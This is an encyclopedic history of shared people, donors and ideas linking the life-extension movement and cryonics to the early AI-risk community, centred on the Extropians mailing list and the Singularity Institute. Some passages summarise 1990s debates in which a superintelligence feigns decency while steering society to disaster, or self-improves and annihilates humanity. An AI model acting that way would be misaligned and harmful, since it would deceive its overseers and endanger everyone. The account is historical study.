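# Shared networks and funders of the life-extension movement and the early AI-risk community

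## What were the life-extension movement and the early AI-risk community?

The life-extension movement is a loose alliance of scientists, campaigners and donors who want to lengthen healthy human life, in some cases without any fixed limit. Their interests included cell biology and preserving bodies by freezing. The early AI-risk community was a small group of writers and researchers who argued, mostly from about 2000 onwards, that a future artificial intelligence far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Between about 1988 and 2012, the two groups shared mailing lists, conference stages and some donors, and several well-known people belonged to both.

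### Transhumanism and the case against death

Much of that contact grew out of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including the lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom records in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Groups devoted to life extension, space colonisation and futurism formed in the 1970s and 1980s but mostly stayed separate. Max More, a British immigrant to California, did much to bring them together. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and the institute's email list introduced many people to transhumanist ideas. More's optimistic and originally libertarian version of transhumanism was called extropianism. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded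 the World Transhumanist Association, which they wanted to be more academically respectable and open to all political views. By the mid-2000s it had about 3,000 members.

Bostrom took part in the history he describes, so his account is an insider's. But the association's official creed, the Transhumanist Declaration, is public, and the March 2009 version covers both ageing and extinction. Its first article mentions overcoming ageing, and its fifth lists reducing existential risks and preserving life and health together as urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The declaration does not show how many members cared about both causes, and Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagreed about whether AI would bring any sudden change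 at all.

Many people in both groups also held a view now called anti-deathism, which holds that death at any age is bad for the person who dies and that technology should overcome it. Anti-deathists see a death at ninety-five as a loss, just as they do a death at thirty, while most people see only the earlier death as a tragedy and the later one as the natural end of a life. The best-known opponent of this view was Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes him urging people to resist the "siren song of the conquest of aging and death".

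### Longer health, longer life, and living to see it

The phrase "life extension" covers several goals that are easily confused. Many scientists who study ageing mainly want people to stay healthy for longer. *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slowing ageing, compares the relief of suffering this could bring to the effect of antibiotics. It also observes that a lifespan of, say, 150 years unnerves many people who would welcome less disease.

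Wanting no fixed limit to life goes further, but it does not mean wanting to be unable to die. One critic of the idea uses the term "medical immortality" for a condition in which age and disease no longer kill anyone but accidents and violence still can.

People who agree completely that death is bad can still disagree about whether they will live to see such a condition, because that depends on when it arrives. A fifty-year-old who thinks the remedy is thirty years off has a very large personal stake in whether it comes ten years sooner, while someone who thinks it is two centuries off has none. Of the wishes called life extension, the wish to live to see it is the one that gives a person reason to hurry technology along, and it matters a good deal for what some of the same people came to think about AI.

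### SENS and the Methuselah Foundation

Aubrey de Grey did more than anyone to make that forecast seem respectable, or at least arguable. According to *Aubrey de Grey*, a profile on Edge, a site for scientists' essays, he began his career in artificial intelligence and turned to biology because he saw so little progress towards a cure for ageing. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), treats ageing as a maintenance problem. The chemistry of staying alive damages cells and tissues, and de Grey proposed repairing this damage periodically instead of slowing the chemistry down. He sorted the damage into seven categories, each with its own foreseeable therapy. In one early project, researchers looked for enzymes that could destroy A2E, a by-product of vision suspected of causing a common form of blindness in old age.

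The programme's most widely appealing argument was arithmetical. In the age range where most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. De Grey argued in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that if medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a person would grow a year older and face roughly the same risk as the year before. If the risk fell any faster, the person's expected remaining years would increase over time. The first therapies would not need to be very good, because a 30% gain in healthy lifespan would give their users about twenty more years, in which better therapies could arrive. If the 10% decline continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

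The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show whether medicine can achieve such a decline, let alone sustain it. De Grey thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and might take 100. He was more confident about mice. With roughly $100 million a year, he saw a high probability that within ten years researchers could triple the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal life. In *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025) cite critics' complaint that SENS has never shown its repairs to be feasible in complex organisms, and they find that the programme tends to blame its limited results on a lack of money.

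Life-extension research was short of money. De Grey and David Gobel ran the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that launched publicly in 2003 with the Mprize, an award for scientists who lengthened the lives of mice. According to Wikipedia's *Methuselah Foundation*, there was one prize for longevity, first won by Andrzej Bartke's team in Illinois, and another for rejuvenation late in life. From 2004 the foundation recruited donors to a club called *The 300*, whose members each pledged $25,000 over 25 years.

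The prize and the research programme turned out to need different people and different appeals to donors. In a comment on *On The Launch of the SENS Foundation*, a post on the pro-longevity blog Fight Aging!, Gobel wrote that the prize fund grew from nothing to $1.5 million between 2003 and 2005 but added only $250,000 in the following years, while SENS raised several million. Even that was a tiny fraction of $100 million a year. Gobel also quoted a veteran of the cause who thought its supporters had to "stop trading coconuts on our little island".

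In 2009 a new SENS Foundation, with de Grey among its founders, took over the research from the Methuselah Foundation, which kept the prize, as Fight Aging!'s *SENS Foundation Launches* (2009) announced. The new foundation paid for laboratory work, held scientific conferences and raised its own funds. It later became the SENS Research Foundation, and in October 2024 it completed a merger with the advocacy group Lifespan.io to form the Lifespan Research Institute.

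### Cryonics and Alcor

Anyone who expected to die before the therapies arrived had one other option, cryonics, which means preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in 1962 with *The Prospect of Immortality*. Two of the first cryonics organisations went bankrupt, and their patients thawed.

Fred and Linda Chamberlain incorporated Alcor, the main provider, in California in 1972, and it later moved to Arizona. Members usually pay through life insurance, and they choose to preserve either the whole body or only the head. After a doctor pronounces death, Alcor's staff cool the patient, replace the blood with chemicals that keep ice from forming, and store the body or head in liquid nitrogen. Alcor's *FAQ*, on the Cryonics Archive site, concedes that present technology cannot reverse the process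 and that nobody has yet been revived. It argues that the survival of the brain's fine structure is what matters, because future medicine might be able to restore the person from it.

Few people took up the offer. Alcor had 959 members and 110 patients at the end of February 2012, according to its magazine, *Cryonics* (2012). Alcor and its main American rival, the Cryonics Institute, together had close to 2,000 members, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. By December 2023 Alcor had about 1,500 members and charged $200,000 to preserve a body, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *For $200,000 you can have your body cryogenically preserved after death* (2023). Alcor's president in 2012 was Max More, the founder of extropianism.

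People who sign up for cryonics have an unusual stake in the distant future, because they need civilisation to last, to become vastly more capable, and to be willing to revive them. That is a plausible reason for a cryonicist to worry about catastrophe, but it does not show that anyone in particular worried for that reason.

### The Singularity and the fear of superintelligent AI

The founding idea of the early AI-risk community was the Singularity, a future point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways no one can reliably predict. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that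 people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Many transhumanists welcomed the prospect of superintelligence because it might solve every problem that had defeated human scientists, including ageing. A few people, above all the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think that the outcome would be disastrous unless somebody worked hard beforehand to prevent it. He pictured a superintelligence as an enormously powerful optimisation process that steers the world towards whatever goal it has. Human values are complicated and nobody knows how to write them down in full, and the machine would have no reason to protect anything its goal left out. Simple rules would not help much, because an AI with an absolute instruction to keep humans from harm might confine everyone indoors. On this view, a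 highly capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous even without malice or malfunction.

Yudkowsky called the alternative Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. He proposed achieving this indirectly, by having the AI work out what people would want if they were better informed and better able to reflect. His argument assumes that machines could gain capability quickly enough to escape correction and that good goals are hard to specify. Many transhumanists expected slow progress, which gave them much less reason to fear.

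Very few people worked on the problem. One of the two main centers of this work was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the institute's tax filings, found that three large gifts totaling $323,000 made up most of its donations in 2007. As of the 2009 accounts, the institute's reserves would not have covered a year of spending. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, reached a wider public and drew about 1,000 people, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). In the *December 2012 Newsletter*, the institute's leaders wrote that they had spent twelve years largely building a movement. They had just handed the Summit over to Singularity University and were turning to research.

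The other home was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005. Anders Sandberg, a long-time member, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first big project dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had discussed the danger from AI for years, but AI became a major research focus only around 2010, and the first technical safety researchers arrived in 2011 and 2012. Even around 2015, the two institutes each had an estimated budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The field was so small that a handful of people also interested in defeating death could make up a noticeable share of it.

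### Organisations and dates

| Organisation | Founded | Later name or fate |
|---|---|---|
| Alcor | 1972 | Alcor Life Extension Foundation since 1977 |
| Cryonics Institute | 1976 | |
| Extropy Institute | 1992 (magazine from 1988) | |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Humanity+ |
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013 |
| Methuselah Foundation | public from 2003 | |
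| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Closed in 2024 |
| SENS Foundation | 2009 | SENS Research Foundation; part of the Lifespan Research Institute since 2024 |

### Shared people, shared money, shared ideas

Different kinds of links between the two groups need different evidence. Shared people are the easiest to establish, from staff lists, membership records and conference programmes. In 2005, for example, the Singularity Institute gave a presentation at a life-extension conference held by the Immortality Institute. In March 2012, de Grey gave a talk in Long Beach, and More spoke on cryonics directly afterwards. Such records prove that people met and listened to one another, but not that they agreed, since conferences invite all sorts of speakers.

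Tax filings and donor lists show the amount and date of a donation, but rarely the motive. *SIAI* gives the account of one donor who was already a member of Alcor and gave money to it, then decided to support the Singularity Institute as well after reading its accounts. Anyone matching the two donor lists would correctly count him as a link. But he said his interest in the institute came from concern about existential risk, and he mentioned Alcor only as another household expense.

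It is much harder to show that one set of ideas influenced the other. Similarity is not enough, because both groups drew on transhumanism and could have taken the same idea from it independently. The Transhumanist Declaration mentions both ageing and extinction but does not derive concern about either from the other. Better evidence would be a text in which an author argues from the badness of death to a conclusion about AI, such as how soon to build it or how much danger to accept. A record of the same author changing their view on death or AI because their view on the other had changed would be stronger still.

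## How did the Extropians mailing list bring the two groups together?

In the early 1990s, the Extropy Institute started an email list where some members argued about both whether anyone could revive a frozen brain and whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. The list's public archive is the fullest surviving record of contact between the two groups.

### Extropy magazine and its institute

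Max More was already active in cryonics when he founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell, who used the name Tom Morrow. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, and in 1986 he helped set up the cryonics organisation that became Alcor UK. He moved to Los Angeles the next year to study for a doctorate in philosophy. *Extropy* covered life extension, AI, space exploration, nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) and mind uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer). Its first few issues had the subtitle "Vaccine for Future Shock". Giulio Prisco, a longtime member of the movement, says in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that he keeps scans of all seventeen issues.

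"Extropy" is the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Max More set out what it stood for in *The Principles of Extropy*. The first principle in the 2003 version, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, is "Perpetual Progress". It calls for more intelligence and wisdom, "an open-ended lifespan", and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on development. Death is one of several limits to overcome. More wrote that the principles did not specify particular beliefs, technologies or policies, so a reader could accept them all without having an opinion about AI. But anyone who accepted them had a good reason to welcome superintelligence, since it would greatly increase intelligence and might also lengthen lives.

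In 1995 The Observer, a British newspaper, described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. The Extropy Institute gave them a magazine and conferences, the fourth of which, in 1999, was about biotechnology. Speakers at a later online summit included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the gerontologist Roy Walford and Michael West, who ran the company Advanced Cell Technology, according to the institute's *Support our future*. The institute's board closed it in 2006, though the email list continued. The board said the mission was "essentially completed", which better describes the institute's daily work of spreading ideas and introducing people to one another than the goal of an open-ended lifespan, which nobody has yet achieved.

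### How the list worked

The Extropians mailing list sent every message to all subscribers, whatever the topic. Someone who subscribed to read about cryonics therefore also received the arguments about AI. Anyone could reply, usually by quoting the earlier message a few lines at a time and responding beneath each part.

Most of these people would otherwise have had little occasion to meet. In 1996 Nick Bostrom was writing from the London School of Economics, Anders Sandberg from a technical university in Stockholm, and the economist Robin Hanson from Caltech. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when he argued with Bostrom in 1998, and he had never been to university. Prisco found the list through the Wired article "Meet the Extropians" and says he made many good friends there. He often corresponded with the programmer Hal Finney, whom he never met in person.

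In a June 1999 post, More recalled that the list began in 1991 or 1992. At first only paying members could join, and they were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else. When another member told Yudkowsky that nobody had archived the early years, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, saying he had kept practically all of it. But the public archive starts in 1996, and Finney complained in 2006 that much of the early discussion was lost. Accounts of the first four or five years of contact between the two groups therefore rely largely on memory.

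The first searchable version of the surviving archive held about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The list moved to a new system in 2003 after technical problems, and adding the later posts brought the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and list member, put a copy of the older archive online so that search engines could find it. He explained this in a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

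Only a small part of the list's traffic concerned AI. *Extropians By Subject*, an index of 1,633 messages from August 2000, lists posts about anti-ageing treatments, Ebola, the Darwin Awards and a robot candidate for president, as well as a post by a prominent cryonicist. In December 1999, a thread called "Preventing AI Breakout" ran alongside others on reincarnation, religion and sociopaths, according to the index *extropians by date*.

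### Who was on it

Websites copy lists of famous Extropians from one another, so the names need checking. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg are easy to confirm because their arguments about AI are in the mailing list's archive. Finney (1998) posted in a discussion of Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity, pointing out that computer simulations could become larger and more detailed, as well as faster, than anything a human mind can model. Dai posted from 1997 to 2003, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

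The evidence that Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, was a regular on the list is weaker. He certainly moved in these circles, and Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists him among those invited to the 1998 discussion. But Hanson also invited the physicist Freeman Dyson and the statistician I. J. Good, and nobody counts them as Extropians for that reason.

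Even a confirmed member of the list may have belonged to only one of the two groups, or to neither. Only members' posts can show what they thought of either set of ideas. Finney, a cryptographer and the first person to receive a bitcoin transaction, discussed cryonics, life extension and AI on the list for years. When he died in August 2014, Alcor preserved him, and More, by then head of Alcor, told the list that he looked forward to throwing a party for Finney's revival. Finney clearly connects cryonics to a place where people discussed AI, but that does not mean he worked on AI risk. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, read the list and occasionally posted, according to Prisco.

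### Arguing about dangerous AI in 1996

In August 1996, participants in a thread called *Thinking about the future* were discussing whether machines might outcompete people. Peter Voss wanted major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted humanity, so that its builders might be able to give it purposes people share. Sandberg doubted that such purposes would last, since a flexible or evolving AI would probably change its goals. Both men liked the idea of developing AI first as an extension of human minds. Sandberg hoped people could then continue into the future as an old but indispensable part of the system, like the brainstem in the human brain.

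On 26 August, More wrote that superintelligence would probably come before really good robots, and so would exist mainly in the computer networks that people used for crucial tasks. It might need people for physical work, which would give them some bargaining power, but it could also extort a great deal from them. He concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values and motivations they built into such machines. He signed the post as president of the Extropy Institute, so this early worry about AI came from the head of the movement. Sandberg agreed but suspected that values would be hard to program, and suggested bringing up an AI somewhat like a child.

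Hanson trusted institutions more than values. The threat of legal and military force prevents much violence between people, and he thought it could restrain machines too. In the worst case, people would hunt down and kill a harmful AI, and perhaps its kin as well. On 3 September Bostrom replied that this might work for a machine somewhat cleverer than a brilliant human, which its owners could switch off if it misbehaved in the laboratory. But he said transhumanists were usually talking about something a million times faster than a human brain. Such a machine might learn enough about society to push it towards disaster by making suggestions that seemed reasonable, while appearing decent and concerned for everyone's welfare. If there were only one such machine and it were malicious, he wrote, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

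Within hours, other members had disputed Bostrom's forecast. Hanson accepted that one malicious machine far ahead of everyone else would have the world at its mercy, but he expected AIs to stay close enough in ability to police each other. Dan Clemmensen thought the forecast was too mild. He argued that an AI could set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described, by adding computing power or discovering better methods, and could then destroy humanity in weeks, not decades, if it wanted to. Even without that aim, he wrote, it would probably destroy people as a side effect unless actively preserving humanity was among its goals.

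Eric Watt Forste accepted that a superintelligence could destroy human civilisation but doubted that it would have a reason to. He argued that it would have many projects and that cooperating with human civilisation would help with a lot of them. Its other aims would therefore outweigh any urge to destroy that civilisation, much as most people's wish for money or sex outweighs their taste for violence. He admitted that he might be "an ostrich about this" and asked for counterarguments.

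Clemmensen had just supplied one. Forste was looking for a reason why a machine would set out to destroy humanity, but a machine could harm people as a side effect without any such reason. Forste's argument also works only while people can offer the machine something it cannot easily get without them. Hanson's objection is harder to dismiss because it depends on how quickly the leading AI would pull away from its rivals, and nobody in 1996 had any evidence about that.

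Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer who read through the archive decades later, was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk the list's members had already covered in 1996. In this thread alone, a handful of people raised self-improvement, deception, the difficulty of specifying goals, harm without malice and competition between AIs within about ten days. Nobody proposed slowing AI down in the posts described here. The founder of extropianism was a cryonicist who worried about AI, but nobody in these posts appealed to ageing or cryonics.

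### Should a superintelligence value human survival?

The two subjects came much closer together in December 1998, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about what a superintelligence should want. Yudkowsky held that if something was objectively right, a sufficiently intelligent machine could be relied on to do it. Bostrom replied that knowing what is good is different from being motivated to do it, as people who are both very intelligent and very wicked show. He therefore wanted to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans, and to give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He wanted the machine to be kind to people and let them upload.

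Yudkowsky thought this was exactly the wrong answer. He warned Bostrom that if the builders defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for trillions of years, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their own boredom, "endlessly screaming". He said he would prefer a quick death. He gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He argued that people would also have to give up improving their own intelligence or accept the same constraints, and that imposing lasting constraints on human minds would make success another hundred times less likely. He wanted builders to program an AI to look for correct answers rather than supply it with a particular set of them.

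Yudkowsky also didn't think that waiting would help. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop and that would run them over if they tried to slow it down. Bostrom answered that people should climb aboard early, while it was moving slowly, and "try to get into the driver's seat". He considered the endless-screaming scenario unlikely, and thought that safeguards could make it even less likely, such as a clause letting humans overrule other laws by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky objected that it would be immoral to guarantee kindness to humans, Bostrom replied that he would still favour it because people want to survive, and the universe had enough resources to allow such generosity.

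In this exchange, Bostrom treated very long life as something a well-designed machine would protect, while Yudkowsky also saw it as something that could make a badly designed machine worse than death. The sides they took are surprising in hindsight, because Yudkowsky argued against building human values into AI and later became the best-known advocate of doing so. He did not explain his changes of mind until a post in January 2001. Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and motivation has held up much better than Yudkowsky's confidence that intelligence would lead to the right motivation.

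Other members were sure that there was little to fear. In March 1999 Billy Brown wrote that he had heard many frightening stories about the Singularity and that none came close to making sense. He thought an AI that could improve itself so fast would soon move on to technologies far beyond nanotechnology and would hardly care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why it wouldn't, and argued that if the machine were even slightly better off with the atoms in human bodies, everyone could die unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical.

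Bostrom evidently felt that such questions got too little attention. In an August 1998 post that also discussed plans for the new World Transhumanist Association, he wrote that he would like risks and downsides to have "a much more prominent place within transhumanism". This suggests he was trying to change his movement's priorities, and it is evidence against the view that the Extropians were already worried about extinction. In 2001 he announced his paper *Existential Risks* to the list, the year before its publication.

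### Frozen brains and the Singularity

In February 2000, list members were debating whether freezing damaged the brain too much to recover the person. Yudkowsky suggested that they consider uploading instead of repair. He asked whether someone who knew the position of every atom in a frozen brain could extract a working model so detailed that the damage from freezing would matter no more than the cell deaths and random disturbances of everyday life. He thought this sounded reasonable, because information that seemed lost at one scale might survive in finer structure.

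Zeb Haradon, another member, had toyed with proving the point using the AI of the day. A neural network would be trained on thousands of pairs of photographs, showing groups of cells before and after freezing, until it could produce a picture of tissue in its original state from a photograph of the ice damage. He said he knew very little about computer vision. Success would have shown only that a program could restore the appearance of some cells, not that it could recover someone's memories.

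Later that month Yudkowsky noticed that two members were arguing about different technologies. Eugene Leitl meant nanomedicine, while Billy Brown meant the technology of beings that might exist after the Singularity. Those beings would be far more capable and might build machines on the scale of the particles inside an atom's nucleus, which could easily read the position of every atom in a frozen brain. Yudkowsky also argued that there are far fewer possible human minds than possible brains, so enough intelligence could make up for some of the missing information.

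If that is right, a frozen patient's prospects depend heavily on how intelligent the rescuers are. A cryonicist then has reason to want superintelligence and to care about its goals, since a machine indifferent to people would have no reason to revive them. But wanting superintelligence does not always lead to concern about its goals. In the thread, Brown expected help from beings beyond the Singularity, though eleven months earlier he had dismissed the idea that they might be dangerous.

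Some members had a low opinion of cryonics. In March 1999 J. R. Molloy called it "entropic", an insult on this list. He argued that scientists able to revive a dead genius could create a greater one, so they would have no more reason to bring back the dead than to rebuild a machine from 1950. Yudkowsky disagreed. Molloy cared about how much talent the future would contain, regardless of whose it was, so his argument left out the loss to the person who dies, which is what anti-deathists object to.

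### What the Extropians expected

How much any of this mattered to a living person depended on when it would happen. In 1995 seven futurists, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive, such as indefinite biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that could consume asteroids. Tabarrok later compared the estimates with what had happened and found Drexler's the least accurate. Drexler had expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, none of which has happened.

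To his credit, Drexler had predicted in 1986 that a worldwide hypertext system would exist within a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined one. And if everything on his list arrived in the next thirty years, his estimates would be off by only a factor of two, which might be a small error in the history of technology. But a forty-year-old who believed him in 1995 could hope to be seventy-one when their frozen friends were revived, and would be a hundred and two if the wait were twice as long. Drexler's estimates were the worst of the seven, so they are a poor guide to what Extropians in general believed, but they do show that a leading figure in these circles thought involuntary death might end in only about thirty years.

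### Recruiting from the list

People who expected so much from technology were an obvious audience for fundraising. On 27 March 2004 the founder of the Longevity Meme website, who goes by the name Reason, posted an appeal for *The 300*, the Methuselah Foundation's donor club. *Join The Three Hundred* included a letter from David Gobel and Aubrey de Grey, and it presented the 25-year pledge as $1,000 a year, or $2.75 a day, about the price of a visit to Starbucks. The club was named after the 300 Spartans who held the pass at Thermopylae, with death as the enemy. The foundation's prize for long-lived mice had raised almost $50,000 in cash since its launch, and nine people had joined the club before the announcement.

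With all 300 places filled, the club would have raised $300,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what de Grey wanted for his research on mice. It is unclear from the post how many of the list's subscribers pledged money, and the nine early members may have heard of the club elsewhere. But the post shows that life-extension campaigners looked for donors on a mailing list where some of the most prominent people worried about AI had been posting for years.

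Yudkowsky had gone to the same subscribers five years earlier, in April 1999, to announce a separate list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He called the Extropians list the new list's original parent and praised its members' intelligence, but he repeated complaints that there was too little talk of what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

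His remedy was to choose the members himself. He wanted AI researchers, science-fiction authors and above all internet tycoons, who he hoped would teach poor enthusiasts some pragmatism and learn some dedication from them. The movement had many intelligent people but very little money, so he was willing to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He wanted members to share advice, introductions and investment, and most posts to be announcements.

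The rules also excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to debate these subjects was to return to the Extropians list. The first offshoot devoted to the Singularity was therefore a place for hastening it. Four months earlier, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued about what a superintelligence should value. That argument would have been off topic on the new list unless it bore on an immediate decision.

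In 2000 Yudkowsky started SL4, another mailing list, for discussing superintelligence, including how to make it safe. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on his scale of how startling an idea about the future was. Some people moved from one list to the next. Dai posted to the Extropians list until 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and he has written on LessWrong since 2009, according to Timelines Wiki. More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, were still debating the future of AI in January 2026, when they met online, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

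## How did transhumanists and immortalists help build the first AI-risk organisations?

Eliezer Yudkowsky launched his mailing list for Singularitarians in 1999, hoping to attract internet entrepreneurs with money to spend. On 27 July 2000, he and two such entrepreneurs, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the US state of Georgia. The date comes from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which draws on the institute's tax forms and archived web pages.

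### A charity for building the Singularity

At first the institute operated mostly over the internet, and transhumanists and futurists gave it money, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted Wikipedia article. The institute's own web page mentioned only individual donors. The two descriptions are compatible, since Yudkowsky had sought support on transhumanist mailing lists. On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three of them, including the Extropians list.

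The institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001 and began accepting donations. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation where Yudkowsky held the title of senior associate, carried the news on its website. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* stated that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The staff would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own design, until it became the first AI to surpass people. Yudkowsky also reminded readers to attend a Singularity group at Foresight's meeting that weekend. In July the institute started work on Flare, a programming language to help build such an AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

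American charities have to state their main purpose on their tax returns, and Timelines uses these statements to trace how the institute's purpose changed. From 2000 to 2006 it was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute added the aim of fostering a community of researchers. From 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and, more broadly, to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In 2013 its purpose became ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact".

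The institute began by trying to build superintelligence, and later focused mainly on trying to make sure that whoever built it did so safely. Yudkowsky's change of view in the early 2000s was a major reason for this shift. But the institute did not completely abandon its original purpose, since the 2013 statement still allowed it to build a superintelligence itself "as necessary".

None of the four statements mentions ageing or death. Someone who wanted to live indefinitely had an obvious reason to support a charity that promised to create a friendly superintelligence, which might cure ageing. That would explain some of the early donations, but the institute's formal purpose did not commit it to life extension.

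### Staff and advisers

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director. Tyler Emerson took the job in March 2004. A month later Emerson announced Michael Anissimov as advocacy director. Anissimov had volunteered for two years and was well known among people interested in the Singularity. He became media director in early 2009 and left in January 2013. Michael Vassar became president in February 2009 and left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that gave patients personalised medical advice.

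Anissimov, Vassar and arguably Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, did the most to present or direct its work after Yudkowsky and Emerson. All three were also active transhumanists. LittleSis, a database compiled by volunteers, lists them as holding positions at Humanity+, the later name of the World Transhumanist Association, but it gives no dates, so they may not have worked for both organisations at the same time. The evidence for Goertzel is better because The World Transformed, a futurist programme, also introduced him as chairman of Humanity+.

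Goertzel's case also shows that a shared employee is weak evidence of shared beliefs. For about three years, he was research director of the institute, the main organisation worried about superintelligent AI, but he was a transhumanist who was trying to build a general AI and rejected the institute's central fear. His work there was limited to OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build a general AI, which the institute helped to found with a grant in 2008. That summer a Google programme paid for eleven interns to work on it. After Emerson left, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. In October of that year he published the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

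Vassar did share the fear of unfriendly AI, according to his biography in the *Advisory Board* of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes ways of surviving catastrophes. The biography says he also supported the institute's proposal for a friendly AI, though he had doubts about how realistic it was.

The Singularity Institute's advisers were better known than its staff. *Singularity Institute* lists Nick Bostrom, Aubrey de Grey, Peter Thiel and Christine Peterson as advisers as of April 2011. Thiel gave money to both life extension and AI-risk work. Peterson had co-founded the Foresight Institute, and LittleSis' *Christine Peterson* lists her as a member of Alcor. De Grey's Lifeboat Foundation biography lists him on the scientific advisory boards of both Alcor and the Singularity Institute.

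An adviser listed on a web page may have done years of work or sent a single email, and de Grey sat on many boards, including those of the Supercentenarian Research Foundation and the Maximum Life Foundation. The institute's list of advisers does show whom it wanted the public to associate with it, and in 2011 that included de Grey, the best-known opponent of ageing.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written popular books about the Singularity and about living long enough to benefit from it, was a director of the institute for a time. He contributed mainly to its conferences.

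### Speaking to immortalists

Before the institute had its own conference, it sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual meeting, in August 2004 and again in July 2005, when the meeting was in Caracas. In 2005 its representatives also gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford University, at the Immortality Institute's life-extension conference and at the Terasem Foundation. The Immortality Institute was an online organisation that campaigned against involuntary death. Terasem, founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, promoted greatly extending human life, partly by preserving people's minds as digital records.

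Two of the three audiences that year were therefore largely people who hoped not to die. The institute described the talks as being about risk, though its speakers may also have told immortalists that superintelligence would save them.

Bruce Klein, who chaired the Immortality Institute, had useful contacts. He spent months travelling around the United States to interview life-extension supporters for a film and collected more than a hundred hours of tape. In Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein*, the blog's author was more interested in the journalists, scientists and businesspeople Klein was meeting than in the film, and suggested using these contacts to fund a prominent life-extension project. He also complained that supporters kept so quiet about their work that even he often didn't hear of it. For a small AI charity whose work was also little known, a conference of such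 people offered an audience that already took radical technology seriously.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. On 13 May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, a conference it had founded with Kurzweil and Thiel. Several veterans of the Extropians list spoke. Bostrom discussed AI and existential risk, and Max More asked whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom". The environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement, gave a talk called "Being good enough".

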